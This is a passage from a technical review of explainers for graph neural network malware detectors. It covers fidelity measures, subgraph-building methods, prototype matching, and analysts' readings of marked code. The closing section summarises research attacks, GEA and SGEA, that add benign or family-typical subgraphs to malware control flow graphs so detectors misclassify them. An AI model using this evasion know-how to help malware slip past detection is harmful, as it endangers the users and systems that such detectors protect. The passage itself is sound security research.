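The effect also appears in the network's embeddings. *GInX-Eval* (Amara, El-Assady and Ying, 2023) compared the embeddings of whole molecules with those of the fragments that explain them. The fragments of toxic molecules lay closer to the non-toxic molecules, and the network classified them as non-toxic, although they were valid toxic fragments.

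How a malware classifier labels unfamiliar graphs can distort the sufficiency and necessity scores. If it labels them malicious, any fragment of a malicious program will seem sufficient and none will seem necessary. If it labels them harmless, every fragment will seem necessary and none sufficient.

Amara and colleagues checked how badly this affects comparisons by scoring three artificial explainers alongside the real ones. "Truth" marked the edges known to determine the label, "Random" marked edges at random, and "Inverse" gave the highest weights to the edges that don't matter. On a collection of handwritten digits turned into graphs, Inverse had by far the best score for sufficiency. On a synthetic collection, Random came first. Truth scored only about 0.5 out of 1 on every collection with known answers except one. On five of the six collections, the top three explainers also changed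 depending on whether the researchers deleted an edge or set its weight to zero.

Some of the low scores for Truth may be correct, since the network may have relied on something other than the edges people consider important. But the edges that Inverse marked seem unlikely to be the best explanation.

### Four replies

One response, from Zheng and colleagues, is to change the graph less. They test necessity by removing a random 10% of the explanation's edges instead of all of them, and sufficiency by keeping the whole explanation and a random 90% of the other edges. They average the results over many random draws. For a graph with 1,000 edges and a 50-edge explanation, the necessity test removes about 5 edges instead of 50, and the sufficiency test keeps about 905 edges instead of 50.

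They tested this on four collections of graphs with known explanations and two types of neural network, which gave eight cases. Starting from the correct explanation, they made progressively worse versions by dropping correct edges and adding irrelevant ones, then checked whether each measure's score worsened. If the necessity measure tracked these errors perfectly, its score would have a correlation of −1 with the number of wrong edges. The original measure's correlations ranged from −1 to +1 and had the wrong sign in four of the eight cases. The new measure reached −0.99 or −1 in seven cases. In the eighth, where the network may have generalised poorly, every version of the measure failed.

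The new measure still gives the whole graph a perfect score, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. Removing less of the graph also makes explanations harder to tell apart, and removing nothing avoids creating unusual graphs but gives every explanation the same score. The evidence for the measure comes from graphs with small, clearly defined patterns, and a malware family may have no single pattern of that kind.

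A second reply is to let the classifier adapt to reduced graphs. In GInX-Eval, Amara and colleagues remove the top-ranked edges from all the graphs, continue training the network on the reduced training graphs, and measure its accuracy on the reduced test graphs. If accuracy still falls, the removed edges held information that the network could not get from the rest of the graph. On a synthetic dataset, removing unimportant edges lowered the original network's accuracy, as the objection predicts, but no longer did so after further training.

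By this test, several popular explainers, including Integrated Gradients and PGExplainer, were no better than random choice, while GNNExplainer did well. However, on all but one of the collections, removing randomly chosen edges did about as much damage as removing the correct ones, so failing to beat random choice is weaker evidence against an explainer than it seems. Amara and colleagues attribute the similar damage to correlations between edges. On MUTAG, the network still reached 85% accuracy after half of the edges were removed at random and it was trained further.

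Further training also changes what the test measures. The adjusted network may learn to use edges that the original ignored, so the result reflects how much information the edges carry about the label, and only indirectly whether the original classifier relied on them. Amara and colleagues do not recommend the test for routine use because the repeated training takes a lot of computation.

The third reply is to keep the graph at its normal size. *BAGEL* (2022) includes a measure that randomises everything outside the explanation and checks whether the classifier's expected score stays about the same. This avoids bare fragments, but in a malware graph, a block filled with random instruction counts may be as unfamiliar to the classifier as a missing one.

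The most modest response is to use fidelity scores only to compare explainers, not as absolute values. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) does this under identical conditions, assuming that the unfamiliarity of the altered graphs then matters less. The GInX-Eval results weaken this assumption, because unfamiliarity changed the ranking of the explainers there. An explainer that leaves scattered edges faces a harder test than one that leaves a single connected piece, even if both have found equally important code.

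### Tests on malware

*A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks for Cyber Malware Analysis* (Warmsley, Waagen and colleagues, 2022) was the first broad comparison of explainers on malware, testing several on a detector that takes control flow graphs as input. Perturbation methods alter the input and measure how the output changes. Gradient methods scored better than these on fidelity and sparsity and took less computation.

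In *On the Consistency of GNN Explanations for Malware Detection*, Shokouhinejad, Higgins and colleagues (2025) built control flow graphs from 2,146 malicious and 510 harmless Windows programs and trained a graph neural network that detected malware with 94.74% accuracy. They ran five explainers on it: Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation, Saliency (the plain gradient), PGExplainer and GNNExplainer. For each explainer, they kept between 5% and 95% of the edges and measured the network's accuracy on the remaining graph.

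They noticed that the usual way of building the subgraph, taking the edges with the highest weights, often leaves scattered pieces, whereas the training graphs were typically in one piece. Their alternative, Greedy Edge-wise Composition, works as follows:

1. Take the edge with the highest weight.
2. Among the edges that touch the part already selected, add the one with the highest weight.
3. Repeat step 2 until the subgraph has the chosen number of edges.

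For example, suppose the weights are 0.9 for A→B, 0.8 for C→D, 0.7 for E→F and 0.4 for B→E, and the limit is three edges. The usual method takes the three edges with the highest weights, which share no nodes. Greedy Edge-wise Composition takes A→B, then B→E, then E→F, which form a chain.

Accuracy was higher with connected subgraphs for every explainer, and for GNNExplainer it nearly doubled at all sizes below 90% of the edges. This is strong evidence for the objection, because the connected subgraphs contain edges with lower weights than the ones they replace. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so accuracy on GNNExplainer's scattered subgraphs cannot have been much above 50%, even when they kept most of the program. Always answering "malicious" would be right about 81% of the time on this mix of programs. The network must therefore have classified many fragments of malicious programs as harmless,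 and building connected subgraphs from the same weights corrected many of these errors.

Requiring a connected subgraph is a drawback when two distant pieces of code work together. If the decoding loop and the sending code are far apart, the method may use its whole block limit near one of them, or fill it with irrelevant blocks on the path to the other.

The explainers ranked in the same order with both ways of building subgraphs, with the three gradient methods first, then PGExplainer, then GNNExplainer. The gradient methods also had the best fidelity scores in both directions.

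### Stability and merged rankings

A trustworthy explanation should survive small, irrelevant changes to the program's graph. To test this, Shokouhinejad and colleagues made 20 altered copies of each graph, ten with some nodes removed at random and ten with some edges removed. The number removed was

$$\lceil \log |X| + 0.01\,|X| \rceil$$

where $|X|$ is the number of nodes or edges. With a natural logarithm, a graph with 1,000 edges loses 17. They kept a copy only if the network gave the same answer and its embedding of the whole graph had barely moved. For each explainer, they then calculated the gap between the highest and lowest fidelity among the copies. If the necessity scores are 0.50, 0.55 and 0.62, for example, the gap is 0.12.

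The gaps were generally narrow for necessity and somewhat wider for sufficiency, especially for the weaker explainers. But this only tests whether the scores are stable. An explainer could mark quite different code in each copy and still pass if each choice scored about the same. An analyst would want to know whether the marked blocks stayed the same, which requires comparing the subgraphs directly.

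The team also merged the two best explainers, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, into a method called RankFusion. It replaces each explainer's edge weights with ranks, because weights from different methods are on different scales. If the two ranks of an edge are close, RankFusion uses the larger one. If they are far apart, it uses the rank from the explainer that gave higher accuracy at that subgraph size. For example, in a graph with 1,000 edges, rank 1,000 is the most important. If ranks count as close when they differ by less than 50, an edge with ranks 900 and 930 gets 930, and an edge with ranks 900 and 300 gets the rank from the more accurate explainer.

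RankFusion's subgraphs gave higher accuracy than either explainer's at every size, though the gain over Integrated Gradients was modest. Some of the gain may come from how RankFusion resolves disagreements between the explainers, which depends on which one is more accurate at each size. Shokouhinejad and colleagues do not describe using a separate set of programs to determine this.

### From blocks to single instructions

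None of these explanations is finer than a basic block. A block may hold dozens of instructions, and the network receives only a combined description of them, so no explainer can identify which one mattered. *Transparent Malware Detection With Granular Assembly Flow Explainability via Graph Neural Networks* (Higgins, Razavi-Far and colleagues, 2026) addressed this with assembly flow graphs, in which every node is a single instruction. Each block of the control flow graph becomes a chain of its instructions. Arrows into the block lead to the first instruction, and arrows out of it leave from the last.

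For the adding program from the first section, counting each step as one instruction, the assembly flow graph has six nodes and six edges instead of four of each. Real programs grow much more, often too much to process directly. Higgins and colleagues therefore work on a smaller graph first, an approach they call Meta-Coarsening:

1. Coarsen the control flow graph by merging connected blocks into "supernodes", keeping a record of which blocks went where.
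2. Train a graph neural network on the coarsened graphs, explain its decisions with Integrated Gradients, and keep the top-ranked part, up to 10% of the nodes.
3. Use the record to trace these supernodes back to their blocks, and the blocks to their instructions.
4. Train a second network on the resulting instruction graphs and explain its decisions in the same way.

Two coarsening methods, Kron reduction and Variation Edges, were tested at several strengths. The published accuracies match a test set of 142 programs, 64 harmless and 78 malicious. The fidelity scores count how many of the network's answers changed, and they cover only programs that it had classified correctly. Higgins and colleagues regard a characterisation score of 0.6 as good because high necessity is hard to achieve.

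| Graph | Accuracy | Necessity | Loss under sufficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, no coarsening | 90.1% | 0.621 | 0.106 | 0.724 |
| Instructions, no coarsening | 88.7% | 0.046 | 0.031 | 0.087 |
| Supernodes, Kron, mild | 88.0% | 0.675 | 0.083 | 0.770 |
| Instructions, Kron, mild | 87.3% | 0.030 | 0.042 | 0.057 |
| Supernodes, Variation Edges, maximum | 81.0% | 0.471 | 0.455 | 0.501 |

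Mild coarsening, which shrinks the graph by a quarter, raised the score for the first network's explanations from 0.724 to 0.770. This increase came from a rise in necessity that corresponds to fewer than eight test programs. Stronger coarsening usually lowered the score, because it merges important and unimportant blocks into the same supernode.

The instruction-level results are much weaker than the block-level ones. Keeping only the selected instructions preserved the second network's answer in about 96% of cases, and removing them preserved it in about 97%. Either part of the graph was usually enough, so the experiment does not show that the selected instructions mattered more than the others.

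Higgins and colleagues instead take the low score as a good sign. They argue that if the first explanation is already necessary and sufficient, no small part of it should also be necessary and sufficient. They propose a measure, $\lambda$, that subtracts the second score from the first. For mild Kron coarsening it is 0.770 − 0.057 = 0.713, the best result in the study. But a useless ranking of the instructions would also give a low second score and a high $\lambda$, so the measure cannot distinguish a tight first explanation from a failed second one. A comparison with randomly chosen instructions would have helped. The second network also never made the original decision, since it learned only from what the first explanation had kept.

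In the last row of the table, at maximum coarsening, the combined score was 0.501, but the separate scores were 0.284 for harmless programs and 0.000 for malicious ones. Judging by these scores, removing the marked subgraph hardly ever changed the answer for a malicious program and nearly always changed it for a harmless one. A network that classifies almost any cut-down graph as malicious would produce this pattern. The combined score looks respectable only because about half of the programs were harmless.

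Both this study and the one by Shokouhinejad and colleagues took all their harmless programs from one collection and all their malicious ones from others. If, for example, the harmless and malicious programs were built with different compilers, an explainer could score well on every measure here by marking code the compiler added.

### When explainers disagree

A classifier gives identical subgraphs the same answer, so explainers that get different accuracies on the same programs at the same subgraph size must have marked different code in at least some of those programs. This is true of the explainers between which Herath and colleagues found large differences. Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation must also have disagreed on some programs, because otherwise RankFusion would have gained nothing by merging them.

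Two explainers can disagree without either being wrong. Amara and colleagues point out in GraphFramEx that sufficient explanations need not be unique, because several parts of a graph may each lead to the same prediction. If a program contains two copies of a decoding loop, one explainer can mark the first copy and another the second, and both subgraphs will pass the sufficiency test. High necessity scores for both subgraphs would instead suggest that they are parts of a combination, like the loop and the sending code. If one subgraph scores badly on both tests, its explainer probably failed on that program, unless the scores are low because the cut-down graph is unlike the graphs the classifier was trained on.

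Studies also disagree about which explainers are best. The malware studies favour gradient methods, and so does *Measuring What Matters* (2026), which compared explainers on four tasks and ranked Integrated Gradients and a simpler relative, Input×Gradient, highest. It attributes this to gradient methods having direct access to the classifier's internal weights, while methods such as GNNExplainer depend on noisy perturbations. That explanation is incomplete, because GNNExplainer also uses gradients to fit its mask. GraphFramEx found gradient methods best on complex real graphs, a simple ranking by network position best on synthetic ones, and no method best at everything. Among the malware studies, Higgins and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients usually ranked first, but that Saliency sometimes did better after coarsening with Variation Edges.

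GInX-Eval reached nearly the opposite conclusion, with gradient methods near the bottom and GNNExplainer near the top. The malware studies scored explainers by running the classifier on cut-down graphs without further training, the practice GInX-Eval was designed to correct. Nobody has settled the question for malware by running both kinds of test on the same classifier. So far, the evidence supports only the claim that gradient methods are fast and find subgraphs on which an unchanged malware classifier tends to make the same decision as on the full graph.

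The two kinds of test would agree more closely if classifiers made fewer mistakes. Zheng and colleagues proved a limit on how far an explanation of the classifier can fall short as an explanation of the true label. Suppose the classifier is wrong with probability $\epsilon$, and the graph holds at most $\zeta$ bits of information about the classifier's answer beyond what the subgraph reveals. Then the information it holds about the true label, beyond the subgraph, is at most

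$$\zeta + h(\epsilon) + \epsilon \log(k - 1)$$

Here $k$ is the number of classes and $h(\epsilon)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $\epsilon$. The proof assumes that any other graph containing the subgraph would get the same subgraph as its explanation. A perfect explanation has $\zeta = 0$, so for a two-class detector that is wrong 5.26% of the time, like the one Shokouhinejad and colleagues trained, the limit is about 0.30 bits. The labels in their collection have only about 0.71 bits of uncertainty. The theorem therefore does not rule out that even a perfect explanation of a detector with almost 95% accuracy misses a large part of what distinguishes malware from harmless programs.

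When explainers work in similar ways, their agreement on a block is weaker evidence than it seems. Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and Saliency all start from the same gradients, so they can make the same mistakes. Agreement between a gradient method and one that only observes the classifier's output, such as GAGE, would be stronger evidence.

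## What does such a subgraph tell a malware analyst?

An explainer returns a list of code blocks or calls, but an analyst wants a statement such as "this program steals saved passwords and sends them to a server". Someone has to read the code to write that statement, and may misread it even when the explainer has correctly identified what the classifier relied on. A password stealer might contain a decoding loop and sending code like those in the invented program, but so might a harmless program that unpacks its own updates and reports its version number to the manufacturer.

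### Reading the marked blocks

In their 2022 comparison of explainers, Herath and colleagues read code that CFGExplainer, their block-ranking explainer, had placed in the top 20%. They examined 11 to 15 samples from each of 11 malware families, looking for suspicious tricks in the instructions and behaviour revealed by calls to Windows functions.

The trick Herath and colleagues reported most often involves return values. In 32-bit Windows programs, functions return their results in EAX, a small storage slot in the processor. If the instruction right after a call overwrites EAX, the result is lost. They took this as a possible sign that malware manipulates what functions return, and their published examples include it for nine of the 11 families.

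Ordinary compiled code does the same thing whenever a program doesn't need the result. In the Bifrose example, the program calls Sleep, which pauses it, and then loads a value into EAX. Sleep returns nothing, so there is no result to manipulate. The Sdbot example calls a function that writes a precise clock reading to memory and uses EAX only to report whether it succeeded, which many programs never check. The call in the Zlob example formats text and returns its length, which programs also often ignore. A pattern that appears in nine unrelated families is more likely to come from compilers than from anything specific to one family.

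XOR encoding is a better clue. XOR flips some of the bits in a value according to a key, and applying the same key again restores the original. In base-16 notation, the key 55 turns the letter A, stored as 41, into 14, and a second pass turns it back into 41. This makes XOR an easy way to hide text or code, and it appears in the examples for six families. Hupigon's instruction combines a single byte with the fixed key 55, as a simple text decoder would. But checksums, encryption libraries and random-number generators use XOR too. In Swizzor's example, the key is all ones, so the instruction flips every bit and may be ordinary arithmetic.

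In Bagle and Vundo, Herath and colleagues found many instructions that do nothing, such as copying a register to itself. Malware can use these to delay execution or confuse analysis tools. The team acknowledged that harmless programs contain them too, and compilers insert them to align code in memory. The Bagle example has six in a row, which looks like this kind of padding. The Vundo example is more suspicious because its do-nothing instructions alternate with working ones, a pattern that alignment wouldn't explain.

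The weakest example, from Swizzor, shows a call to a routine labelled "SEH prolog", followed by an instruction that loads a value into EAX. SEH stands for structured exception handling, Windows' mechanism for handling errors while a program runs, and Microsoft's compiler adds this routine to functions that use it. The "manipulated" call is therefore compiler support code. The classifier also recognised Swizzor better than any other family from 20% of the blocks, at 96%. One example cannot establish that support code was responsible, but it does show that an explanation can score high for sufficiency and reveal nothing about behaviour.

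The reading of Ldpinch, a family of password stealers, came closest to an analyst's report. The marked blocks contained calls that start a new process and open a pipe, a channel for passing data between parts of a system. Two parallel threads then connect the pipe to the network, one sending out what it reads from the pipe and the other writing incoming data into it. This could let a remote attacker control the new process, though legitimate remote-administration tools relay data in much the same way.

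HOLMES, the pattern miner from 2010, had found quite different behaviour in Ldpinch, such as sending out a list of installed security fixes and getting past the firewall. Both accounts could be correct, because HOLMES recorded what the malware did in a short run, while Herath and colleagues read code that may execute only when an attacker connects. An analyst with only one account would have an incomplete picture of the family.

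### Meaning that the classifier never received

The classifier in this study received 12 numbers for each block, such as how many calls, data moves, comparisons and constants the block contained. These numbers did not identify which Windows functions a program called, so the classifier could not distinguish a block that calls Sleep from one that starts a new process if their counts and surroundings matched. They also did not include the value of an XOR key.

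So the classifier cannot have detected what the remote-control code in Ldpinch does. At most, it used the instruction counts and connections of the code's blocks, and the analysts identified what those blocks do. Their reading supports the claim that the marked region contains interesting code, but not that the classifier assigned the program to Ldpinch because of what this code does.

Even the more modest claim needs a comparison with the unmarked 80% of the blocks. If those blocks contain just as many XOR instructions and suspicious calls, the ranking has not helped the reader. Herath and colleagues did not report reading any unmarked blocks.

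Saqib and colleagues, whose classifier received richer descriptions of each block, also examined what their explainer, GAGE, had marked. They found XOR in three families, sometimes with instructions that rotate bits, which may indicate a decoding routine. In Gamarue they found many data moves, unexplained fixed numbers and a jump to a function named DllFunctionCall, which they interpreted as a way to evade analysis. However, DllFunctionCall belongs to the support library of Visual Basic 6, and ordinary programs in that language use it to call other libraries, so the jump is mainly evidence of the language used. Their classifier also performed worst on Gamarue, missing 56% of the samples.

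In the harmless programs, GAGE marked exception handling and security cookies. A security cookie is a value that a program places in memory and checks later to detect an overflow. Saqib and colleagues took both as signs of carefully built software. But the compiler generates both, so a classifier that relies on them may have learned which compiler settings are common among the harmless files. Exception-handling code counted as a sign of harmless software in one study and a malicious trick in the other. Both explainers may be right about their own classifiers, but the code doesn't indicate what the program is for in either case.

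### From single explanations to a library

An analyst who has worked out what a piece of code does would like to know when it turns up again. For this purpose, Shokouhinejad, Razavi-Far and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Explanations via Subgraph Matching for Malware Detection*, stored explanations as prototypes, reference examples for comparison with new programs. Their method, SubMatch, adds a second explanation to that of an ordinary explainer:

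1. Train a graph neural network to separate malware from harmless software, using control flow graphs.
2. Run an explainer on each training program that the network classifies correctly, and build a connected subgraph from the highest-ranked edges.
3. Give the subgraph to the network on its own. If the network assigns it the same label as the whole program, store it as a malicious or benign prototype.
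4. When the network flags a new program as malware, search its graph for every stored prototype with VF2, the exact matching algorithm.
5. Score each block by the prototypes that cover it.

SubMatch gives a block one point for each malicious prototype that matches it. If only benign prototypes match, the block loses one point for each, and a block without matches scores 0. If both kinds match, SubMatch ignores the benign ones, so a block with one malicious match and 40 benign matches scores 1.

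The team chose this rule to be cautious, but it discards the evidence an analyst needs to recognise compiler code. Start-up code that appears in a single malicious prototype would be marked as malicious in every program that contains it, however many benign prototypes include it. Showing the number of malicious and benign prototypes that contain the code would avoid this.

The collection contained 115 malicious and 320 benign Windows programs. The team set aside a fifth for testing, including 23 malicious ones, and tried 36 combinations of network, explainer, matching rule and graph type. With the strictest matching, which requires the same connections and identical block descriptions, the best combination found at least one malicious prototype in 16 of the 23 malicious test programs. With the same explainer and matching rule, a second type of network found one in 15 programs and a third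 in 12. No malicious program matched a benign prototype.

The looser setting still requires the same connections, but two blocks match if the cosine of the angle between the lists of numbers describing them is at least 0.9. The cosine is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. For example, (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.4) match because their cosine is about 0.91. Shokouhinejad and colleagues illustrated it with one malicious program, in which some blocks matched prototypes of both kinds. They did not report how many test programs this setting matched.

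Finding a second explanation for 16 of 23 programs is a promising start, but the other seven have none, and this is the best of 36 results on the same test programs. Strict matching also fails if a single instruction in a block changes, much as overly specific labels keep a miner from finding a family's shared patterns. The team did not keep malware families separate between training and testing, so some of the matches may come from near-copies of training programs.

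The larger gap is that the team did not report how often malicious prototypes occur in harmless programs, because SubMatch examines only programs that the network has already flagged. The group's overview, *A Research and Development Portfolio of GNN Centric Malware Detection* (Shokouhinejad, Higgins and colleagues, 2025), also describes this restriction. The test set contained about 64 harmless programs that could have supplied the figure. Without it, a match shows that the code resembles code from earlier malware, but not that such code is rare in harmless programs.

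The check in step 3 does not fill this gap. It tests only sufficiency, with the usual weakness on cut-down graphs, and no analyst checks what the stored code does.

The prototypes also carry only the labels "malicious" and "benign", with no description of behaviour. Interpreting them could be worth the effort if an analyst read each prototype once and attached a note, such as "decodes the server's address". Every later match would then come with the note, and the analyst could delete prototypes that turned out to be compiler code. The library would then resemble the signatures that Feng and colleagues mined for Android families, although those came from comparing labelled apps and these come from one network's decisions.

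### Explanations that reveal a shortcut

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in a particular collection but has little to do with what makes a program malicious. It can produce high test accuracy because the test programs usually come from the same collection. An explanation can reveal the shortcut when it marks code that no analyst would care about.

Packing could mislead a classifier. In *Guided Malware Sample Analysis based on Graph Neural Networks*, Chen, Lin and colleagues checked 75,257 malicious and 44,953 harmless Windows files for well-known packers and found 5,903 packed files among the malicious ones but only eight among the harmless ones. A classifier trained on all of these files could learn that a common packer means malware. It would almost never be wrong about the packed files in this dataset, but it would raise a false alarm whenever a legitimate company used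 such a packer. The team removed the files it had identified as packed before training, although many malicious files with custom packers remained.

Chen and colleagues also tried to balance the periods their programs came from. If most of the malware is older than the harmless software, a classifier can separate the two by signs of age, such as outdated libraries.

Sometimes researchers find the suspicious feature only after training. Chen and colleagues describe earlier work by Demetrio and others on MalConv, a detector that reads a file's raw bytes. Their results suggested that it relied partly on the DOS header, a part of the file left over from an older operating system and hardly used by modern Windows programs. Bose and others later agreed that header information mattered but found that other parts of the file could also account for the result.

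An odd explanation may mean that the classifier took a shortcut or that the explainer made a mistake. An analyst can check by testing the classifier on programs for which the suspected shortcut would give the wrong label. For example, if an explanation highlights start-up code from a certain compiler, the analyst can test harmless programs built with that compiler. If the classifier flags them much more often than other harmless programs, it probably relies on the compiler. Otherwise, the explainer may have marked the wrong code.

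Counting how many harmless programs contain the marked code, as a subgraph miner would, also helps. But even if none do, the code may be a library that only this malware author happened to use, so a person still has to read it.

Wrong labels can cause a similar problem. If the antivirus scanners that supply the labels confuse two families that share a packer, the classifier may learn to recognise the combined group by its packer, and a faithful explainer will highlight the packer. If a library of prototypes were sorted by family, a sample whose highlighted code mostly matched another family's prototypes would be a good candidate for relabelling. SubMatch sorts its prototypes only into malicious and benign, so it cannot yet identify such samples.

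When an explanation marks unpacking code, the classifier hasn't necessarily learned a shortcut. Chen and colleagues ran their system on the first stage of WastedLocker, ransomware that hides its main program behind a custom packer. The system's ten highest-ranked edges included the functions that decrypt and load the hidden program, and one that checks the environment it runs in. An analyst has to find these functions before going further, so the explanation shows where to start. But it gives no information about the hidden program, which the static graph doesn't contain.

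### Do explanations help analysts work?

Chen and colleagues also made one of the few attempts to compare explanations with what human analysts had considered important. Their system, MalwareExpert, trains a graph neural network on function call graphs in which each function has a numerical description, and then ranks the calls between functions in three ways. One ranking comes from GNNExplainer. The other two are simpler and are based on how much the network's score changes when a single call is removed, or when the two functions it connects are removed along with all their calls.

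The human annotations used in the comparison came from Lumina, a service through which users of the analysis tool IDA Pro share the names and comments they give to functions. The team assumed that people annotate functions they find relevant. They removed standard library functions and collected the annotations for three ransomware programs: 43 functions for Lockbit, 30 for Phobos and 16 for WannaCry. For each program, they measured what share of the top-ranked calls was needed to have every annotated function within a few steps of at least one of those calls.

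In the best case, Phobos with a limit of three steps, the top 2% of calls (about 16 of 807) led to all 30 annotated functions. Each of the program's 291 functions has on average between five and six links to others, counting calls in both directions, so a few starting points can reach much of the program in three steps. The team did not report how many randomly chosen calls would have been needed, which makes the saving hard to judge.

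The result for WannaCry was much worse at first, since GNNExplainer needed about 90% of its 174 calls. The network had been trained on other kinds of malware but no ransomware. After Chen and colleagues added 200 ransomware samples to the training data, the network's detection performance stayed about the same, but the share of calls needed fell to 15%, or about 26 calls.

This is stronger evidence than the Phobos figure, because only the training data changed, while the program, the annotations and the explainer stayed the same. But it covers only one program, and the measure requires every annotated function to be within reach, so one remote function can raise the share greatly. Part of the fall from 90% to 15% could come from one or two functions.

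Chen and colleagues concluded that training a good detector and training a good explainer are different tasks. Ransomware, like many other kinds of malware, has to break into a computer and stay there. Unlike them, it then searches for files and encrypts them. A network that has never seen ransomware can detect it from the first two activities. An accurate explanation of that decision will point to the code for breaking in and staying, rather than the encryption code the analyst most wants to find, because the network didn't need to recognise encryption.

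The functions' contents also mattered more than the pattern of calls. When the team replaced every function's description with zeros, accuracy fell from about 97% to 68% on a dataset that was half malware. MalwareExpert presents its explanations as calls, so it points analysts to functions but doesn't show what in them influenced the network.

The team also checked four programs against published expert reports. In Phobos, GNNExplainer marked functions that list files and encrypt data. In the information stealer AZORult, it marked functions that collect data from Internet Explorer. Following the calls two steps further led to code that steals browser passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. In WannaCry, it marked functions that scan the internal network and connect to other machines. These are useful leads, but the team had expert reports to compare them with, and relevant code is easier to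 recognise when one already knows what the program does.

Neither Chen and colleagues nor Herath and colleagues timed analysts working with and without explanations, so this evidence doesn't show whether explanations save time. A fair trial would also need a group that received random highlights. It would have to count mistakes too, because an analyst who trusts a misleading highlight may finish sooner with the wrong answer.

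Work on Android has the same aim. In *Explainable Android Malware Detection and Malicious Code Localization Using Graph Attention*, Ipek and Sen (2025) present XAIDroid, a system motivated by slow manual analysis and a shortage of experts. It represents an app by its API calls, which are calls to functions that Android provides, and uses attention weights to locate malicious code. In *Enhancing android malware detection explainability through function call graph APIs*, Soi, Sanna and colleagues (2024) warned that explanations of Android detectors may be unrelated to an app's malicious functions.

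Explanations may also help the people who maintain a detector. Andresini, Appice and colleagues (2026), in *Anakin*, trained a graph neural network on API calls, evaluated it on 26,527 Android apps and used GNNExplainer to show which kinds of calls influenced its decisions. They report that the explanations help to find out why the detector misses malware. For example, suppose someone adds a small spying routine to a popular game and the detector passes the app as harmless. If the explanation marks only code from the original game, the maintainers learn that the game's code outweighed the routine, and they might then classify parts of an app separately. For this purpose, the explanation has to be right only about the classifier, so it can be useful even if the marked code reveals nothing about what the malware does.

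## What have attacks guided by these patterns shown?

Analysts can use a discriminative subgraph to learn what a classifier relies on, and so can attackers. An adversarial example is an input altered to make a classifier give the wrong answer, and researchers build such examples to find out how easily a detector fails. The results also test explanations, because if a classifier recognises a malware family by a certain pattern, adding that pattern to other programs should make the classifier assign them to that family.

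Of the two main studies here, one adds mined patterns to a program and the other changes the parts an explainer has marked. Both alter the program after the classifier has been trained. Explanations can also guide poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (2020) describes this approach, and *Explainability-based Backdoor Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks* (2021) describes it for graph neural networks in general.

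### Adding benign graphs to malware

The first study grew out of an earlier attack called GEA (Graph Embedding and Augmentation). Abusnaina, Khormali and colleagues (2019), in *Examining Adversarial Learning against Graph-based IoT Malware Detection Systems*, tested GEA on a detector for malware that infects small internet-connected devices. The detector was a neural network that received 23 statistics about each program's control flow graph, rather than the graph itself: the numbers of nodes and edges, the density, and five summary values (such as the mean and the maximum) for each of three kinds of centrality and for the lengths of shortest paths.

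GEA joins the graph of a whole benign program to the graph of a malware sample, in a way meant to leave the malware's behaviour unchanged. The detector classified 7.67% of the malware as benign when the benign graph had 2 nodes, 95.48% when it had 24, and 100% when it had 455. The team also tried six general-purpose attacks that change the 23 numbers directly. Four always succeeded, but a working program with the resulting numbers may not exist.

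Adding a whole benign program makes the file bigger and easier to notice. In *Subgraph-based Adversarial Examples Against Graph-based IoT Malware Detection Systems*, Abusnaina, Alasmary and colleagues therefore added a small mined pattern instead, a method they called SGEA. They used CORK to find subgraphs of at least five nodes that were common in one class and rare in the others.

Their collection had 8,670 programs: 3,000 benign ones, 3,000 from the Gafgyt malware family, 2,408 from Mirai and 262 from Tsunami. They trained two neural networks of different designs on the same 23 statistics. The networks detected malware with 98.96% and 98.67% accuracy on unaltered programs.

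Adding patterns typical of benign programs to malware made both networks classify every malware sample in the test as benign. These patterns averaged 6.8 nodes for the first network and 6.9 for the second. Adding malware patterns to benign programs made the first network misclassify 22% of the programs and the second 34%. GEA was more effective on benign programs, making each network misclassify about 60% of them.

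These programs are small, so 6.8 nodes is a larger addition than it sounds. The median-sized malware graph that the team picked for its GEA tests had 43 nodes, and seven more would enlarge it by about a sixth. The comparison with GEA is also uneven, because SGEA had several chances to succeed on each sample. It tried its patterns in order of size and stopped when the classification changed. GEA joined the same benign graph to every sample, and a 10-node one fooled the networks 51% and 61% of the time. Some of SGEA's advantage may come from the extra attempts rather than from the patterns themselves.

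The number of nodes needed also depends on the task. When the first network classified graphs as "benign" or as one of the three families, patterns of about 7 nodes were enough to make it misclassify malware, but making it classify malware as "benign" took about 20 nodes.

The attack assumes a well-informed attacker. The team mined its patterns from the same programs it had used to train the classifiers, and SGEA needs the classifier's output after every attempt. *A Deep Learning-based Fine-grained Hierarchical Learning Approach for Robust Malware Classification*, a follow-up by the same group, calls the attack black-box, meaning that the attacker sees only the classifier's output. That is true of the classifier, but an outsider would still have to collect and label similar programs.

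An attack that works on a malware graph may not work with the malware itself. Abusnaina, Anwar and colleagues (2021) later noted in *ML-based IoT Malware Detection Under Adversarial Settings* that changing a program's control flow in this way requires its source code. They lacked the source code of their malware, so they tested such changes only on graphs. The SGEA malware also came as compiled files, and the team reported no test in which an altered sample ran, so the 100% result shows only how two classifiers respond to altered graphs.

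### Family patterns that did not produce the family's label

The SGEA results for individual families are more informative about explanations than the 100% figure. The follow-up paper shows a seven-node pattern mined from Gafgyt and notes that joining it to another program should ideally make the model classify that program as Gafgyt. This is targeted misclassification, in which the classifier must assign one particular wrong label. The table shows how often a family's patterns produced that family's label, for the first network and then the second.

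| Patterns mined from | Added to benign programs | Added to Gafgyt | Added to Mirai | Added to Tsunami |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gafgyt | 3% / 46% | – | 17% / 19% | 11% / 41% |
| Mirai | 2% / 0% | 33% / 57% | – | 24% / 59% |
| Tsunami | 0% / 0% | 7% / 36% | 5% / 13% | – |

Adding one family's patterns to another family's programs made both networks misclassify the programs in every case, but usually not as the family the patterns came from. The team tried all the patterns in the set before counting a failure, so an unlucky choice of pattern does not explain the low success rates. The Tsunami column is the least certain because the test set had only 52 Tsunami programs.

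Much of this follows from the classifier's design, because none of its 23 statistics records whether a particular pattern is present. For example, a program with 43 nodes and 60 edges has a density of 3.3%. Adding a seven-node pattern that brings 11 more edges raises the counts to 50 and 71 and lowers the density to 2.9%. Any other seven-node pattern with 11 edges would change these three numbers in the same way, so only the centrality and path statistics could differ between the two. The classifier responds to the changes in the statistics, regardless of which family the pattern came from.

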